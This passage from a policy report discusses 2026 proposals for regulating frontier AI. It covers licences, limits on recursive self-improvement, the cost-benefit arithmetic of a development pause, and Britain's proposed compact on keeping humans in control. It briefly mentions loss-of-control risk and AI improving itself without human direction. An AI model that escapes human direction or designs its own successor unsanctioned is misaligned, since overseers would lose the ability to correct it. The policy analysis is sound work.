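- Bengio asked the UN Security Council for licences for frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reported.
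- Several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies*, replied for the Future of Life Institute that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement.
- CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) also urged limits on recursive self-improvement.

Whether a slowdown counts as risk-based regulation depends on what would end it. OpenAI's own measures after the Hugging Face incident were conditional. In August it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence that its models behaved as intended. A law or a licensing scheme could work the same way, with longer delays for models that posed greater risks. That would be risk-based regulation with a risk acceptance criterion, although somebody would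 still have to decide how much evidence was enough.

A pause of fixed length for every frontier developer is different. It would treat a careful company and a careless one alike, and would end on a set date whether or not anybody had become safer. But a regulator could still use risk analysis to decide whether to impose one. If a pause costs C and prevents a disaster with a loss of L, it is worth having when it lowers the probability of the disaster by more than

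C / L

Suppose a six-month pause would cost the world $200 billion in delayed benefits, and the disaster would cost $20 trillion. To be worth it, the pause would have to lower the probability of the disaster by more than one percentage point. Somebody should support the pause if they think it would lower the probability by two points, and oppose it if they think the reduction would be a tenth of a point. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is very strong here because nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of an event that has never happened.

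The number also depends on who pauses. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber abilities. If only the leading American companies paused for six months, others could catch up, and much of the benefit might disappear. An agreement that covered everyone would avoid this but would be much harder to reach and enforce.

Limits on recursive self-improvement would regulate an activity inside the company. They could apply before a model is finished or a customer uses it, and so earlier than any rule in the AI Act that depends on a product reaching the market. Such limits can still belong in a risk-based law. The AI Act's top tier consists of bans, and Britain's HSE normally considers some risks unacceptable whatever the benefits. Defining the activity is harder, because AI already writes a lot of software for AI companies,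 and a rule would have to distinguish a model that fixes an engineer's code from one that designs its own successor.

### A call for human control

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). He warned that AI could soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants to use that position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

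As a principle, "always" rules out any tolerable level of risk. Of the four aims that Coglianese and Ebers describe, it comes closest to eliminating risk, as the Delaney Clause tried to do for food additives. It also resembles an absolute right, which no benefit can outweigh. On this reading, a developer couldn't defend a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control by pointing to the diseases its model might cure.

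No test can show that the chance is zero, so inspectors would have to accept less than certainty. They would probably check a model that runs a power station more strictly than one that summarises emails. The principle could then serve as the goal of a law whose duties grew with the risk, much as aviation regulators want no crashes but set engineers a maximum failure rate. Disclosure and independent checks, two of the compact's planned subjects, are already common in risk-based laws.

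The compact doesn't yet have a text that would settle which reading is right. Britain has no dedicated AI law either, although a parliamentary committee called for one in September. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).
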